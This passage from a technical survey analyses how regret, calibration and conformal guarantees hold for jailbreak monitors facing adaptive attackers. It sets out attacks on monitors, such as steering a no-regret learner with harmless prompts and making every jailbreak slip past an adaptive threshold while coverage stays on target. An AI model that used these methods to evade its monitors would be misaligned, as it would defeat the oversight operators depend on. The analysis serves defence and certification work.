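The operator should therefore draw a new monitor after each prompt arrives. If the operator kept one monitor for a whole conversation, the attacker could identify that monitor from its first few verdicts. Even with hidden draws, about 11% of attacks could succeed, so an attacker who wants a single answer may need only about nine attempts.

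### Policy regret

External regret compares monitors on the prompts that arrived, but the attacker might have sent different prompts to another monitor.

For example, suppose an operator chooses between two monitors each day. Monitor A explains its refusals, and attackers use the explanations to improve their attacks for the next day. Monitor B explains nothing. The attack success rate depends on both yesterday's and today's monitor:

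| | A today | B today |
|---|---|---|
| A yesterday | 40% | 50% |
| B yesterday | 5% | 10% |

On any given day, A stops more attacks than B. A learner that minimises external regret therefore moves to A, and the attackers' success rate settles at 40%. The learner's external regret is close to zero, because B would have let through more of the same attacks. But if the operator had used B every day, the attackers would have learned less and succeeded only 10% of the time.

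Arora and colleagues introduced policy regret to measure this difference. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice when the attacker reacts to that choice from the beginning:

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

As before, f_t is the loss in round t as a function of all the learner's choices so far. In the example, always using A has a policy regret of 30 percentage points per day. For an oblivious attacker, policy regret and external regret are the same. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation when the attacker is adaptive. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can reduce its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. An operator could do this by provoking attackers into an attack that defeats every monitor.

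Unfortunately, no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an attacker with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an attacker who reacts only to the learner's first choice:

1. Pick a monitor y that the learner uses in the first round with probability p greater than zero.
2. If the learner does start with y, every later attack succeeds, whichever monitor it uses. Otherwise, no attack ever succeeds.
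3. The learner's expected loss is about pT, but any other monitor, used from the start, would have had no loss.

With ten monitors, there must be one that the learner has at least a 10% chance of starting with, so its expected number of errors in 10,000 rounds is about 1,000. Its external regret is zero because all the monitors do equally well in every round.

This attacker is artificial, but real attackers also have long memories. If someone uses the first monitor's verdicts to help build a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the jailbreak remains available after the defender switches to another monitor.

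The learner can do better if the attacker reacts only to the learner's last m choices. It can then divide the rounds into batches, use one monitor throughout each batch, and update its weights only when the batch ends. In the two-monitor example, the attacker succeeds about 40% of the time during a month of A and about 10% during a month of B, so the learner moves to B. Arora and colleagues show that this method keeps policy regret to order T^(2/3), even if the learner sees only the losses of the monitors it used.

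Their bound is much weaker than the one for external regret, though. With ten monitors, a million rounds and m = 1, its main term is about 109,000 errors, or 11% of all prompts. With m = 10, it is about 600,000.

Low policy regret doesn't imply safety either. Suppose the attacker in the ten-attack example always sends the attack that the previous round's monitor misses. Any fixed monitor then fails in every round after the first. A learner that also failed every time would have a policy regret of about zero, while Hedge would stop nearly nine attacks in ten. External regret is the more useful guarantee here.

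### Steering a learner

An attacker who knows how the learner updates its weights can also use harmless prompts to set up a later attack. Suppose a strict monitor blocks every prompt with an odd wording and a lenient monitor allows them all. The attacker first sends 5,000 harmless prompts with this wording, and the strict monitor is wrong about all of them. The attacker then sends 5,000 harmful prompts with the same wording. Hedge keeps using the lenient monitor almost until the end because the strict monitor's earlier errors still lower its weight. Nearly all the attacks succeed, yet regret is low because either monitor alone would also have made 5,000 errors.

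In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) compared what an attacker can gain by such planning with the Stackelberg value, which is the most an attacker can average by announcing a fixed mix of moves and letting the defender choose its best reply. In the example, the attacker could have done just as well by announcing an equal mix of harmless and harmful prompts. Deng and colleagues prove that when a no-regret defender has only two options, planning the order of moves never gains the attacker more than a negligible amount per round over the Stackelberg value.

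With three options it can gain much more, as their example shows. The first number in each cell is the attacker's payoff, and the second is the defender's:

| Attacker's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An attacker who announces a fixed mix can't average more than 0. The only positive payoff comes from playing Bottom against Right. But if the attacker plays Bottom more than half the time, the defender's best reply is Middle, which gives the attacker −2. Otherwise, Right gives the attacker 0 or less on average.

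Against a learner, the attacker can play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner first settles on Left, which gives the attacker a payoff of 0. After the switch, Left soon falls behind, while Middle's total is still low from its first-half losses. The learner therefore moves to Right and stays there for most of the second half, which gives the attacker 2 per round. Over the whole game, the attacker averages about 1 per round instead of 0. This works against any learner, such as Hedge, that rarely uses an option whose total payoff has fallen far behind.

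The defender has almost no external regret, because its total payoff is about 0 and no single option would have done noticeably better. But it could have earned 1 in nearly every round of the second half by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of missed gain. It is the most a learner could have gained by choosing a fixed replacement for each option separately and playing it every time it had played the original. The defender's swap regret here is about T/2.

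Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, describe low swap regret as low external regret on each set of rounds in which the learner made the same choice. They show that it is equivalent to a form of calibrated coverage when the choices are prediction thresholds. Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker can't average noticeably more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. Blum and Mansour had already shown how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, so an operator who expects an attacker to steer the monitor has a good reason to use such an algorithm.

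Even with this protection, the attacker can, under mild conditions, get close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. If every monitor misses the same attack, the attacker can repeat it without steering the learner. Swap regret also takes the attacker's prompts as given, so, like external regret, it doesn't account for how the attacker would have reacted if the learner had chosen differently.

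If the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, ordinary no-regret learning already limits steering, because the attacker's average payoff can't stay noticeably above the minimax value, the most the attacker can guarantee against any defender. A smaller gain is still possible. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that an attacker who knows the learner's update rule can often gain an additional amount of order √T in total, even when the learner has only noisy information about its losses. Hedge's regret bound is of the same order, so a certifier shouldn't dismiss the 107 extra errors as an artefact of a loose proof.

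In monitoring, the two sides' interests usually aren't exactly opposed, because blocking a harmless prompt hurts the operator without necessarily helping the attacker. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal steering plan in such games is NP-hard in general, even against a known learner. This gives an operator only weak protection, because the result concerns the hardest games and an attacker may be satisfied with a simple plan, such as sending harmless prompts first and harmful ones later.

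### Losses the operator doesn't see

Step 3 of Hedge requires the loss of every monitor on every prompt. The operator can run all ten monitors, but to compute their losses, the operator also has to know whether the prompt was harmful. As with the learners that abstain, the operator usually lacks this label when a jailbreak succeeds.

Suppose 10,000 prompts include 100 attacks. A strict monitor stops all the attacks but blocks 80 harmless prompts, so it makes 80 errors. A lenient monitor misses all the attacks and blocks 20 harmless prompts, so it makes 120. If the operator treats every prompt as harmless unless someone reports it, and nobody reports the attacks, the strict monitor's 100 correct blocks are recorded as errors. The strict monitor then has 180 recorded errors and the lenient one has 20, so Hedge shifts weight to the lenient monitor. The regret bound still holds for the recorded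 losses, but it doesn't limit regret measured by actual errors.

The operator could have people review a random share q of the prompts and multiply each reviewed loss by 1/q. The estimated losses are then correct on average, provided that the reviewers judge accurately and the attacker can't tell which prompts they will review. But these losses are larger and rarer, which weakens the guarantee. The textbook's version of the Hedge bound for such losses limits average regret to 2√((T ln N)/q). With ten monitors, 10,000 prompts and a 1% review rate, this limit is about 3,000 errors, ten times the limit when people review every prompt.

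### Errors that aren't equally harmful

Regret also depends on how the operator scores different errors. Suppose one monitor stops all 100 attacks but blocks 200 harmless prompts, while another allows everything. If all errors count equally, the first monitor makes 200 errors and the second makes 100, so Hedge will give the second more weight.

The operator can fix this by giving a wrongly blocked prompt a loss of 0.01, since Hedge works with any losses between 0 and 1. The first monitor then has a total loss of 2 and the second has 100. But the bound of 107 is on the same scale, so it allows extra loss equivalent to 107 successful attacks, which is more than the traffic contains.

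A different bound is much tighter when one monitor has a low loss. The randomised weighted majority algorithm, which is almost the same as Hedge, has an expected loss of at most (1 + ε)L + (ln N)/ε, where L is the best monitor's loss and ε is a learning rate below one half. With L = 2 and ε close to one half, the bound is less than 8. The operator doesn't know L in advance, but some methods achieve nearly the same result without it.

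Even this bound may be too weak for the worst harms. A single answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could do more damage than thousands of insults. If the operator assigns that answer a loss of 1, the bound for ten monitors still permits more than four such failures, even when one of the monitors is perfect. Online learning identifies reliable monitors by observing which ones fail, so it is a poor way to prevent a harm that a developer can't accept even once.

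### A jailbreak defence that learns online

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) tests a defence that updates itself during an attack. A small language model rewrites each prompt before the main model sees it. In training, the small model first learns to turn jailbreaks back into plain harmful requests, then gets rewards for rewrites that make the main model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

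The updates continue after deployment. If the main model's reply contains one of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to produce a clearer refusal. The aim is to stop attackers from finding a small change that turns a refusal into an answer. Because an attack program sends many similar prompts, the system reduces any part of an update that repeats the direction of earlier updates. Without this step, the attack success rate on Llama 3 was about 11 percentage points higher.

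The experiment used four attack programs on GPT-4o mini and five on each of two open models. These are the average attack success rates, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard:

| Main model | No defence | Rewriter without online updates | Rewriter with online updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

Online updates lowered the success rate for every combination of attack and model. They had little effect on answers to harmless prompts, which still scored slightly better than with no defence. This is good evidence that learning during an attack can help against these programs.

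Kaneko and colleagues report experimental results but no regret bound, and Hedge's guarantee doesn't apply to their defence. Hedge chooses from a fixed list of options and needs to know the loss of each one, whereas their defence adjusts a neural network and learns only from prompts that the main model refused. A successful jailbreak isn't refused, so it triggers no update. If the main model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, the update may reinforce the mistake, although the system also retrains on old harmless examples to limit this.

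The test conditions probably favoured the defence as well. About a third of the test requests were harmful, which gave the rewriter far more attacks to learn from than it would see in ordinary traffic. Two of the attack programs stopped after 20 and 40 prompts, whereas UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers used 660,000 queries. All the programs were also older than the defence, so none tried to steer its updates. An attacker could do so, and *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can run low-regret algorithms too.

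## Calibration and coverage when the attacker chooses the data

A monitor can report a probability instead of a verdict, such as a 10% chance that a prompt is a jailbreak. The monitor is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the prompts given a 10% forecast turn out to be jailbreaks. Like a regret bound, a calibration guarantee can hold for any sequence of prompts, including one that attackers choose in response to the monitor.

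### Calibration error

Suppose a monitor forecasts 10% for 1,000 prompts, of which 130 are jailbreaks, and 60% for another 500, of which 280 are jailbreaks. The first group has 30 more jailbreaks than forecast and the second has 20 fewer, so the calibration error is 50. In general,

calibration error = Σ |m(p) − p · n(p)|, summed over every forecast value p,

where n(p) is the number of prompts with forecast p and m(p) is the number of those that were jailbreaks. Dividing by the total number of prompts, T, gives the average error, which is 3.3 percentage points here.

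An opponent who sees each forecast in advance can make any forecaster badly calibrated. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) explains the argument, which goes back to Dawid and Oakes in 1985. The opponent makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. Every forecast below 50% is therefore too low by more than 50 points, and every other forecast is too high by at least 50. With probabilities measured from 0 to 1, the calibration error totals at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

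An attacker with a copy of a deterministic monitor can run draft prompts through the copy, then send jailbreaks only when the forecast is below 50% and harmless prompts only when it is 50% or higher.

### Escaping by randomising

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that randomising lets a forecaster stay calibrated against an attacker who chooses the data. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of a jailbreak. The attacker must choose a prompt before seeing the result, so jailbreaks are about equally common after both forecasts. If half the prompts are jailbreaks, each forecast is off by only one percentage point. If more than half are, the forecaster moves to a higher pair. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes a procedure of this kind that randomises only between two neighbouring values on a grid.

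Foster and Vohra's bound on the expected calibration error is of order T^(2/3). A short proof by Sergiu Hart shows where the exponent comes from:

1. Suppose the forecaster knows the attacker's strategy, and so knows the probability that the next prompt is a jailbreak. It rounds this probability to the nearest of the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. Rounding adds at most T/(2m) to the calibration error.
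2. The attacker's own randomness adds some error too. A group of n prompts contributes about √n/2 at most, and the m + 1 groups together contribute at most √((m + 1)T)/2 on average.
3. Setting m to about T^(1/3) makes the two terms roughly equal, and they add up to about T^(2/3).
4. The minimax theorem removes the assumption in step 1. In a finite game where both sides can randomise, if the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy it knows in advance, it also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

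With a million prompts and m = 100, the bound is about 10,000, or one percentage point per prompt. The attacker may know the forecaster's method and every past forecast, but must not see the current one.

Nobody knows the best possible exponent. An attacker who decides by fair coin flips forces an error of order √T, which was the best lower bound for two decades. Qiao and Valiant raised it to T^0.528 in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020). *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) raised it again to T^0.54389 and was the first to bring the upper bound below T^(2/3), though it didn't specify by how much. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a forecaster that stays below T^(2/3) and also runs in a reasonable time. The best explicit upper bound is T^0.66294, from *Explicit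 Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026).

For a million prompts, ignoring constants, the lower bound on calibration error is about 1,800 and the upper bound is about 9,500. Dagan and colleagues prove their lower bound with an oblivious attacker, so even one who never reacts to the forecasts can force an error well above √T.

### Forecasts that leak

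Many operators can't rely on hiding the current forecast, since an attacker may have a copy of the monitor. Foster and Hart call forecasts "leaky" when the opponent sees them in advance. They prove that smooth calibration, which is weaker than ordinary calibration, can still be guaranteed when forecasts are leaky.

Ordinary calibration treats forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01% as unrelated. Smooth calibration lets errors at nearby forecasts cancel out. Let y_t be 1 if prompt t is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't, and let p_t be its forecast. Then

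smooth calibration error = max over f of Σ f(p_t)(y_t − p_t),

where f takes values between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than its input, so |f(p) − f(p′)| ≤ |p − p′|. Without this last condition, the maximum would equal the ordinary calibration error, because f could pick the worst sign for each forecast separately. The condition on f is therefore exactly what the guarantee gives up.

Foster and Hart illustrate the difference with a forecaster who alternates between 50.01% and 49.99% against the opponent of Dawid and Oakes. The event never happens when the forecast is 50.01% and always happens when it is 49.99%. Over 10,000 rounds, the ordinary calibration error is 5,001, but the smooth error is only 0.5.

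This is a poor guarantee for a monitor that blocks every prompt with a forecast of at least 50%. In the example, it blocks 5,000 harmless prompts and allows 5,000 jailbreaks, so every verdict is wrong. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, note that smooth calibration is the relevant property for people whose decisions vary smoothly with the forecast. With a fixed threshold, the decision changes abruptly from allow to block. An operator could block with a probability that rises gradually with the forecast, but about half of these jailbreaks would still get through.

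Smooth calibration is easy to achieve, though. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T + 1 Distance to Calibration*, give a simple deterministic method. They measure the distance to calibration, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. The smooth calibration error is never more than twice this distance. The method keeps records for an imaginary forecaster who can choose between two neighbouring grid values after seeing the outcome:

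1. Before each round, find two neighbouring values such that the imaginary forecaster's past forecasts at the lower one have been too low overall (or exactly right), and those at the higher one too high (or exactly right). Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low.
2. Announce either value.
3. After the outcome, record the higher value for the imaginary forecaster if the event happened and the lower value if it didn't. The new error has the opposite sign to the old one, so the total at each grid value never exceeds 1.

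With grid spacing 1/m, the imaginary forecaster's calibration error is at most m + 1. The announced forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most 1/m per round, or T/m in total. Adding these bounds and setting m = √T gives a distance to calibration of at most 2√T + 1. For 10,000 prompts the bound is 201, or about two percentage points per prompt, and it holds even against an attacker who sees every forecast first.

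Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that no forecaster can guarantee a smooth calibration error below order √T. Fair coin flips aren't enough to prove this, because a forecaster can cancel its past errors by slightly adjusting later forecasts. When the number of events so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts, Ji and Gu's attacker therefore makes further events more likely. A forecaster that tries to cancel the excess then has to make forecasts that are systematically wrong in another way. If the gap between events and forecasts still reaches √T/3 in either direction, the attacker repeats one outcome until the end so that the gap can't shrink. The same bound holds for oblivious attackers, so adapting to the forecasts changes the smooth calibration error by at most a constant factor.

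### A threshold that moves after every miss

Coverage has a similar guarantee. Split conformal prediction sets a threshold once and relies on exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keeps adjusting the threshold and makes no assumption about the data.

Suppose a monitor scores how badly each of the labels "harmful" and "safe" fits a prompt, from 0 to 1. Its prediction set contains every label with a score of at most q. If the set contains only "safe", the model answers. If it contains only "harmful", the monitor blocks the prompt. Otherwise a person decides. A miss is a round in which the set leaves out the true label. After each round, the operator finds out the true label and updates the threshold:

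q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and η is the step size. A miss raises the threshold, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set lowers it slightly.

This is the version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024). The original method updates the error level from which the threshold is computed, but the proof is the same:

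1. The threshold can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Above 1, the set contains every label, so there is no miss and the threshold falls. Below 0, the set is empty, so there is a miss and the threshold rises. It therefore stays within an interval of length 1 + η.
2. When we add up the updates over T rounds, all the intermediate thresholds cancel, leaving q_{T+1} − q_1 = η · (number of misses − αT).
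3. The left side is at most 1 + η in size, so the number of misses differs from αT by at most (1 + η)/η.

With α = 1% and η = 0.05, the number of misses differs from the target by at most 21. Over 10,000 prompts the target is 100, so the monitor makes between 79 and 121 misses. No step of the proof depends on who chose the prompts or what they knew, so the result holds even if the attacker sees the scores, the update rule and the current threshold.

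The guarantee is this strong partly because it is easy to satisfy. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a learner can get 90% coverage by predicting the full set of labels on 90% of rounds and the empty set on the rest. This requires no knowledge of the data and gives no useful information, so a monitor that did it would send every prompt to a person.

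Adaptive conformal inference can meet its coverage target without giving useful intervals. Bastani and colleagues ran it on stock-market data sorted by score, so that each day was harder to cover than the last, and it met its target by giving the largest possible interval on most days. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that with a constant step size, the threshold swings forever between covering almost nothing and covering almost everything, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

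Shrinking the step size over time can stop these swings when the data are stable, but it weakens the guarantee because the final step size appears in the denominator of the bound. If η_t = t^(−0.6), the bound for 10,000 prompts allows about 500 misses above the target instead of 21.

### Coverage within subsets of rounds

Stronger guarantees require the right coverage within particular sets of rounds:

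| Guarantee | Coverage is close to the target among |
|---|---|
| Marginal | all rounds |
| Threshold-calibrated | rounds with about the same threshold |
| Group-conditional | rounds whose prompts belong to a given group |
| Multivalid | rounds with about the same threshold and prompts from a given group |

Threshold calibration rules out the uninformative solution, because that solution's coverage would be 100% on the rounds with the full set and 0% on the others. Groups can overlap, so an operator could ask at the same time for 99% coverage on each of prompts in French, prompts about chemistry and prompts from new accounts.

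Bastani and colleagues give an algorithm, MVP, with multivalid coverage against adaptive attackers. It looks for two neighbouring thresholds, one with too much past coverage and one with too little, and randomises between them, much as a calibrated forecaster does. On the sorted stock-market data, MVP's thresholds followed the rising scores and its intervals had sensible widths.

The proof requires that the attacker never concentrate the scores on one point. If every true label scored 0.7, any threshold would cover all the cases or none. An attacker who repeats one jailbreak causes this problem, but Bastani and colleagues suggest that the operator can fix it by adding a little random noise to the scores.

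For a group of n prompts, the coverage error is at best of order 1/√n, the same as ordinary sampling error. This is about one percentage point for 10,000 prompts but ten for 100, so the guarantee is weakest for rare groups.

### Which kinds of regret imply coverage

An online learner with low regret on the pinball loss, the usual loss for a threshold, might seem to get close to the right coverage automatically. The average of this loss over a distribution is smallest when the threshold covers the target share of cases. For a 50% target, the loss is half the distance between the threshold and the true label's score.

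Ramalingam and colleagues give an example in which a learner has negative external regret but zero coverage. The true label's score alternates between 0.5 and 1, and the learner's threshold alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. The learner loses 0.05 per round, while the best fixed threshold loses 0.125. But the learner's threshold is always 0.1 below the score, so it never covers the true label.

Low external regret implies coverage if the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the learner ignores each case's features. If the learner uses those features, the implication fails even for independent draws, because the features can determine the right threshold for each case and the learner's threshold can still be slightly too low every time.

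Low swap regret closes this gap. In the example, the learner could have reduced its loss to zero by using 0.5 whenever it used 0.4, and 1 whenever it used 0.9, so its swap regret is large. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret and threshold-calibrated coverage imply each other, provided the scores are spread out enough. Low swap regret within every group is likewise equivalent to multivalid coverage.

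Adaptive conformal inference gets its coverage from the limits on its threshold. Ramalingam and colleagues extend this argument to groups. They give each group its own adjustable number and set a prompt's threshold by adding the numbers for the groups it belongs to. The proven limit on excess misses in each group grows like √T, where T is the total number of prompts. For 10,000 prompts the limit is about 100, ignoring constants, so it guarantees nothing for a group of 100 prompts. The errors in their experiments were much smaller.

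### Where the permitted misses fall

Coverage of 99% over 10,000 requests permits 100 misses. If the traffic includes 100 requests for help with a weapon, the monitor can miss all of them and still meet its target.

An attacker can make every jailbreak succeed against adaptive conformal inference while coverage stays on target. Suppose α = 1%, η = 0.05, and the threshold is at 0.60. Ordinary users send 99 harmless prompts. The monitor's prediction set contains the correct label each time, so the threshold falls by 0.0005 per prompt, to 0.5505. The attacker then sends a jailbreak that looks safe, so the label "harmful" fits it badly and scores 0.9. Because this score is above the threshold, the set contains only "safe", and the model answers. The miss raises the threshold by 0.0495, back to 0.60. After 100 repetitions, all 100 jailbreaks have succeeded and coverage is exactly 99%.

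Threshold calibration doesn't prevent a monitor from missing every jailbreak. If 1% of the prompts at every threshold are jailbreaks, the monitor can miss all of them and still have 99% coverage at every threshold.

Group coverage would help if "jailbreak" could be one of the groups. But Ramalingam and colleagues' definition requires the learner to know at the start of a round whether a case belongs to a group, and an operator who knew which prompts were jailbreaks wouldn't need a monitor. The operator can instead use groups based on visible features, such as prompts that mention pathogens. This limits misses on openly dangerous prompts, but attackers can disguise the subject of a question. It is harder for them to avoid a group such as prompts from accounts that the monitor recently blocked, but they can still leave it by opening a new account.

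The operator can get closer to the goal by keeping a separate threshold for the label "harmful" and moving it only after a prompt turns out to be harmful. The three-step proof then applies to the harmful prompts alone. With 100 jailbreaks, α = 1% and η = 0.05, at most 22 succeed, whatever the attackers know. With η = 1, at most three do. (Both figures assume that the people who review unclear cases never make a mistake.)

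This protection may place a heavy burden on ordinary users. With η = 1, a single miss raises the threshold by 0.99. The monitor may then block every prompt or pass it to a person until it has caught dozens more jailbreaks. The limit also counts all jailbreaks equally, so an attacker can still use the three successes on the worst requests.

Like Hedge, it depends on the operator discovering every successful jailbreak. If nobody reports them, each jailbreak the monitor catches lowers the threshold and nothing raises it, so the monitor becomes steadily more permissive.

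### When the monitor rarely learns the truth

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives no feedback on whether its prediction sets were correct. In each round, it can either give a set or request the true label. A monitor could request a label by passing the prompt to a person or a stronger model.

The OCPQ algorithm works like Hedge with random human review. It keeps a weight for each threshold on a finite list and queries the true label with probability T^(−1/3). A threshold's reward is 0 if its prediction set would have missed the true label. Otherwise the reward is between β and 1, and is higher for stricter thresholds. A higher β therefore puts more emphasis on coverage and less on small sets.

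With |M| thresholds on the list, the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln |M|) + 1)/T^(1/3).

With 32 thresholds, the second term is 22 percentage points for 10,000 prompts and 4.7 points for a million. Even with β = 1, guaranteeing 99% coverage would require about 105 million prompts, and at that setting OCPQ is not rewarded for returning anything but the full set. The formula is somewhat pessimistic for monitoring because it counts every request for a label as a miss, although a person who receives the prompt may handle it correctly.

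Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts that includes adversarial rewrites. Using only plain prompts, they trained a small classifier to assign each prompt to one of 14 categories, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. Its accuracy was 79% on plain prompts and 59% on adversarial ones. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ's coverage on adversarial prompts was 72%, and its sets averaged three categories. With only eight thresholds, coverage was 78%, but the sets averaged almost six categories.

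Compared with adaptive conformal inference, which received the true label of every prompt, OCPQ received about 5% of the labels and needed slightly larger prediction sets for the same coverage. This is encouraging for operators who can review only a few prompts, but the results pool all 14 categories, so they don't show how many harmful prompts the classifier would have treated as safe.

The guarantee covers only oblivious attackers, who may still know the classifier, the algorithm and the target. The adversarial prompts in the dataset are weaker still, because their writers weren't responding to this monitor. Skalse and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

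### Passing the test without knowing anything

A certifier might use calibration to test whether a developer understands its own monitor. For each prompt, the developer gives a probability that it is a jailbreak, and the certifier then reveals whether it was. The developer passes if the calibration error is low. But Foster and Vohra's forecaster passes this test on any sequence of outcomes without using the prompts.

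Most other tests have the same weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any test that someone who knows the true probabilities would pass. He proves that there is a way to produce forecasts that pass it on every sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the minimax theorem in the same way as Hart's:

1. Treat the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and nature chooses the outcomes.
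2. If the forecaster knew the probabilities nature was using, it could announce them and would very probably pass.
3. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that very probably passes whatever nature does.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extends this to many more tests. It also shows that some tests do catch ignorant forecasters, but those tests require the forecasts that the forecaster would have made after events that haven't happened. In *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), for example, the expert must start by submitting a complete theory that gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. A developer could do this by giving the certifier a fixed copy of the monitor, though a developer that relies on secrecy may be unwilling to.

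Weaker requirements also make testing possible. Stewart shows that a tester with prior beliefs about the data can usually catch ignorant experts, if the test is allowed to fail true experts with a small probability under those beliefs. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test that needs only the forecasts made along the way and works when the data are exchangeable. A certifier can meet that condition by shuffling a fixed set of test prompts, but not with live attackers who respond to the monitor.

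A certifier could also withhold the labels until the developer has submitted every forecast, since Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs them to correct its earlier errors. Even then, a developer who knows that half the test prompts are jailbreaks can be well calibrated by forecasting 50% every time.

Comparing two developers is more informative. Suppose the second developer forecasts 90% for half the prompts and 10% for the rest, and is also well calibrated. Calibration alone can't separate the two, but the certifier can compare the probabilities their forecasts gave to the labels that actually occurred. After 20 prompts, the second developer's forecasts will typically have made those labels about 1,600 times as probable as the first's did. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true distribution, a simple test based on their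 track records can identify which one, with any desired reliability and within a fixed time. The certifier needs no prior knowledge of that distribution.

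## Randomised monitors, equilibrium and the limits of filtering

The minimax theorem lets a forecaster stay calibrated without understanding the prompts. An operator can also apply it to a monitor's verdicts to limit how often attacks succeed, even if the attacker knows how the monitor works.

### The value of the game

Suppose an operator has a finite list of usable monitors and draws one at random for each prompt, choosing monitor m with probability q(m). An attacker picks from a set A of attacks, choosing attack a with probability p(a). As before, L(m, a) is the success rate of attack a against monitor m. The game is zero-sum, because the operator loses whatever the attacker gains. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

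min over q of max over a of Σ q(m)L(m, a) = max over p of min over m of Σ p(a)L(m, a).

The operator commits first on the left side and the attacker commits first on the right, but moving second doesn't help when both players can randomise. Both sides equal V, the value of the game. The two randomised strategies that achieve V form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

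Hedge's regret bound gives a short proof:

1. Let the operator run Hedge over N monitors for T rounds, while the attacker answers each round's probabilities with the best attack against them. The average success rate is then at least the left side.
2. The attacks sent over those rounds amount to one fixed mix. Some single monitor would therefore have kept the average success rate at or below the right side.
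3. Hedge's average is at most √(ln N / 2T) above that monitor's, so the left side exceeds the right by at most this amount. The amount shrinks to zero as T grows, and the left side is never the smaller one, so the two are equal.

The operator is guaranteed that no attack in A succeeds with probability above V. As with Hedge, this holds even if the attacker knows everything except the current draw. The strategy needs no feedback after deployment, unlike Hedge, because q never changes. However, to calculate V, a certifier has to know how every attack in A performs against every monitor, and an attack outside A may succeed with probability above V.

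### Ten monitors and a fresh draw

Suppose again that there are ten monitors and each attack evades exactly one of them. If the operator chooses each monitor with probability 10%, every attack succeeds 10% of the time. The operator can't do better, because an attacker can pick at random, with equal probability, among ten attacks that each evade a different monitor, and so evade any monitor 10% of the time. So V is 10%.

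With a fresh draw for every attempt, the attacker has a 90% chance of at least one success after 22 attempts. Randomness delays a successful attack but doesn't prevent one indefinitely. The delay can still be useful, because an operator who bans an account after three blocked prompts would stop 73% of accounts before their first success.

The operator could instead draw one monitor at installation and keep it secret. Which choice is better depends on the attacker:

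| Attacker | Fresh draw each time | One draw at installation |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one copied jailbreak 22 times | 90% chance of a success | 10% chance of a success |
| Tries ten attacks that each evade a different monitor | 65% chance of a success | Certain to succeed |
| Knows the same ten attacks and makes 10,000 attempts | About 1,000 successes | Nearly 10,000 successes |

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues studied the attacker in the first row in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). Each time the attacker repeats an input, a randomised classifier has another chance to make a mistake, whereas a classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives the same answer every time. They tested this on randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. Smoothing with fresh noise was less robust to repeated attempts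 than smoothing with fixed noise at every setting they tried.

Lucas and colleagues advise developers to avoid randomness where possible. This is good advice against an attacker who can only resend one input, but the table's other rows show its disadvantage against an attacker who can try different attacks.

The 10% also depends on using only one monitor per prompt. If the operator can run all ten, a majority vote stops every attack in this example, because nine of them catch each one. The vote then becomes an eleventh monitor in the game, and attackers will look for prompts that fool most of the ten.

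### Committing to a published monitor

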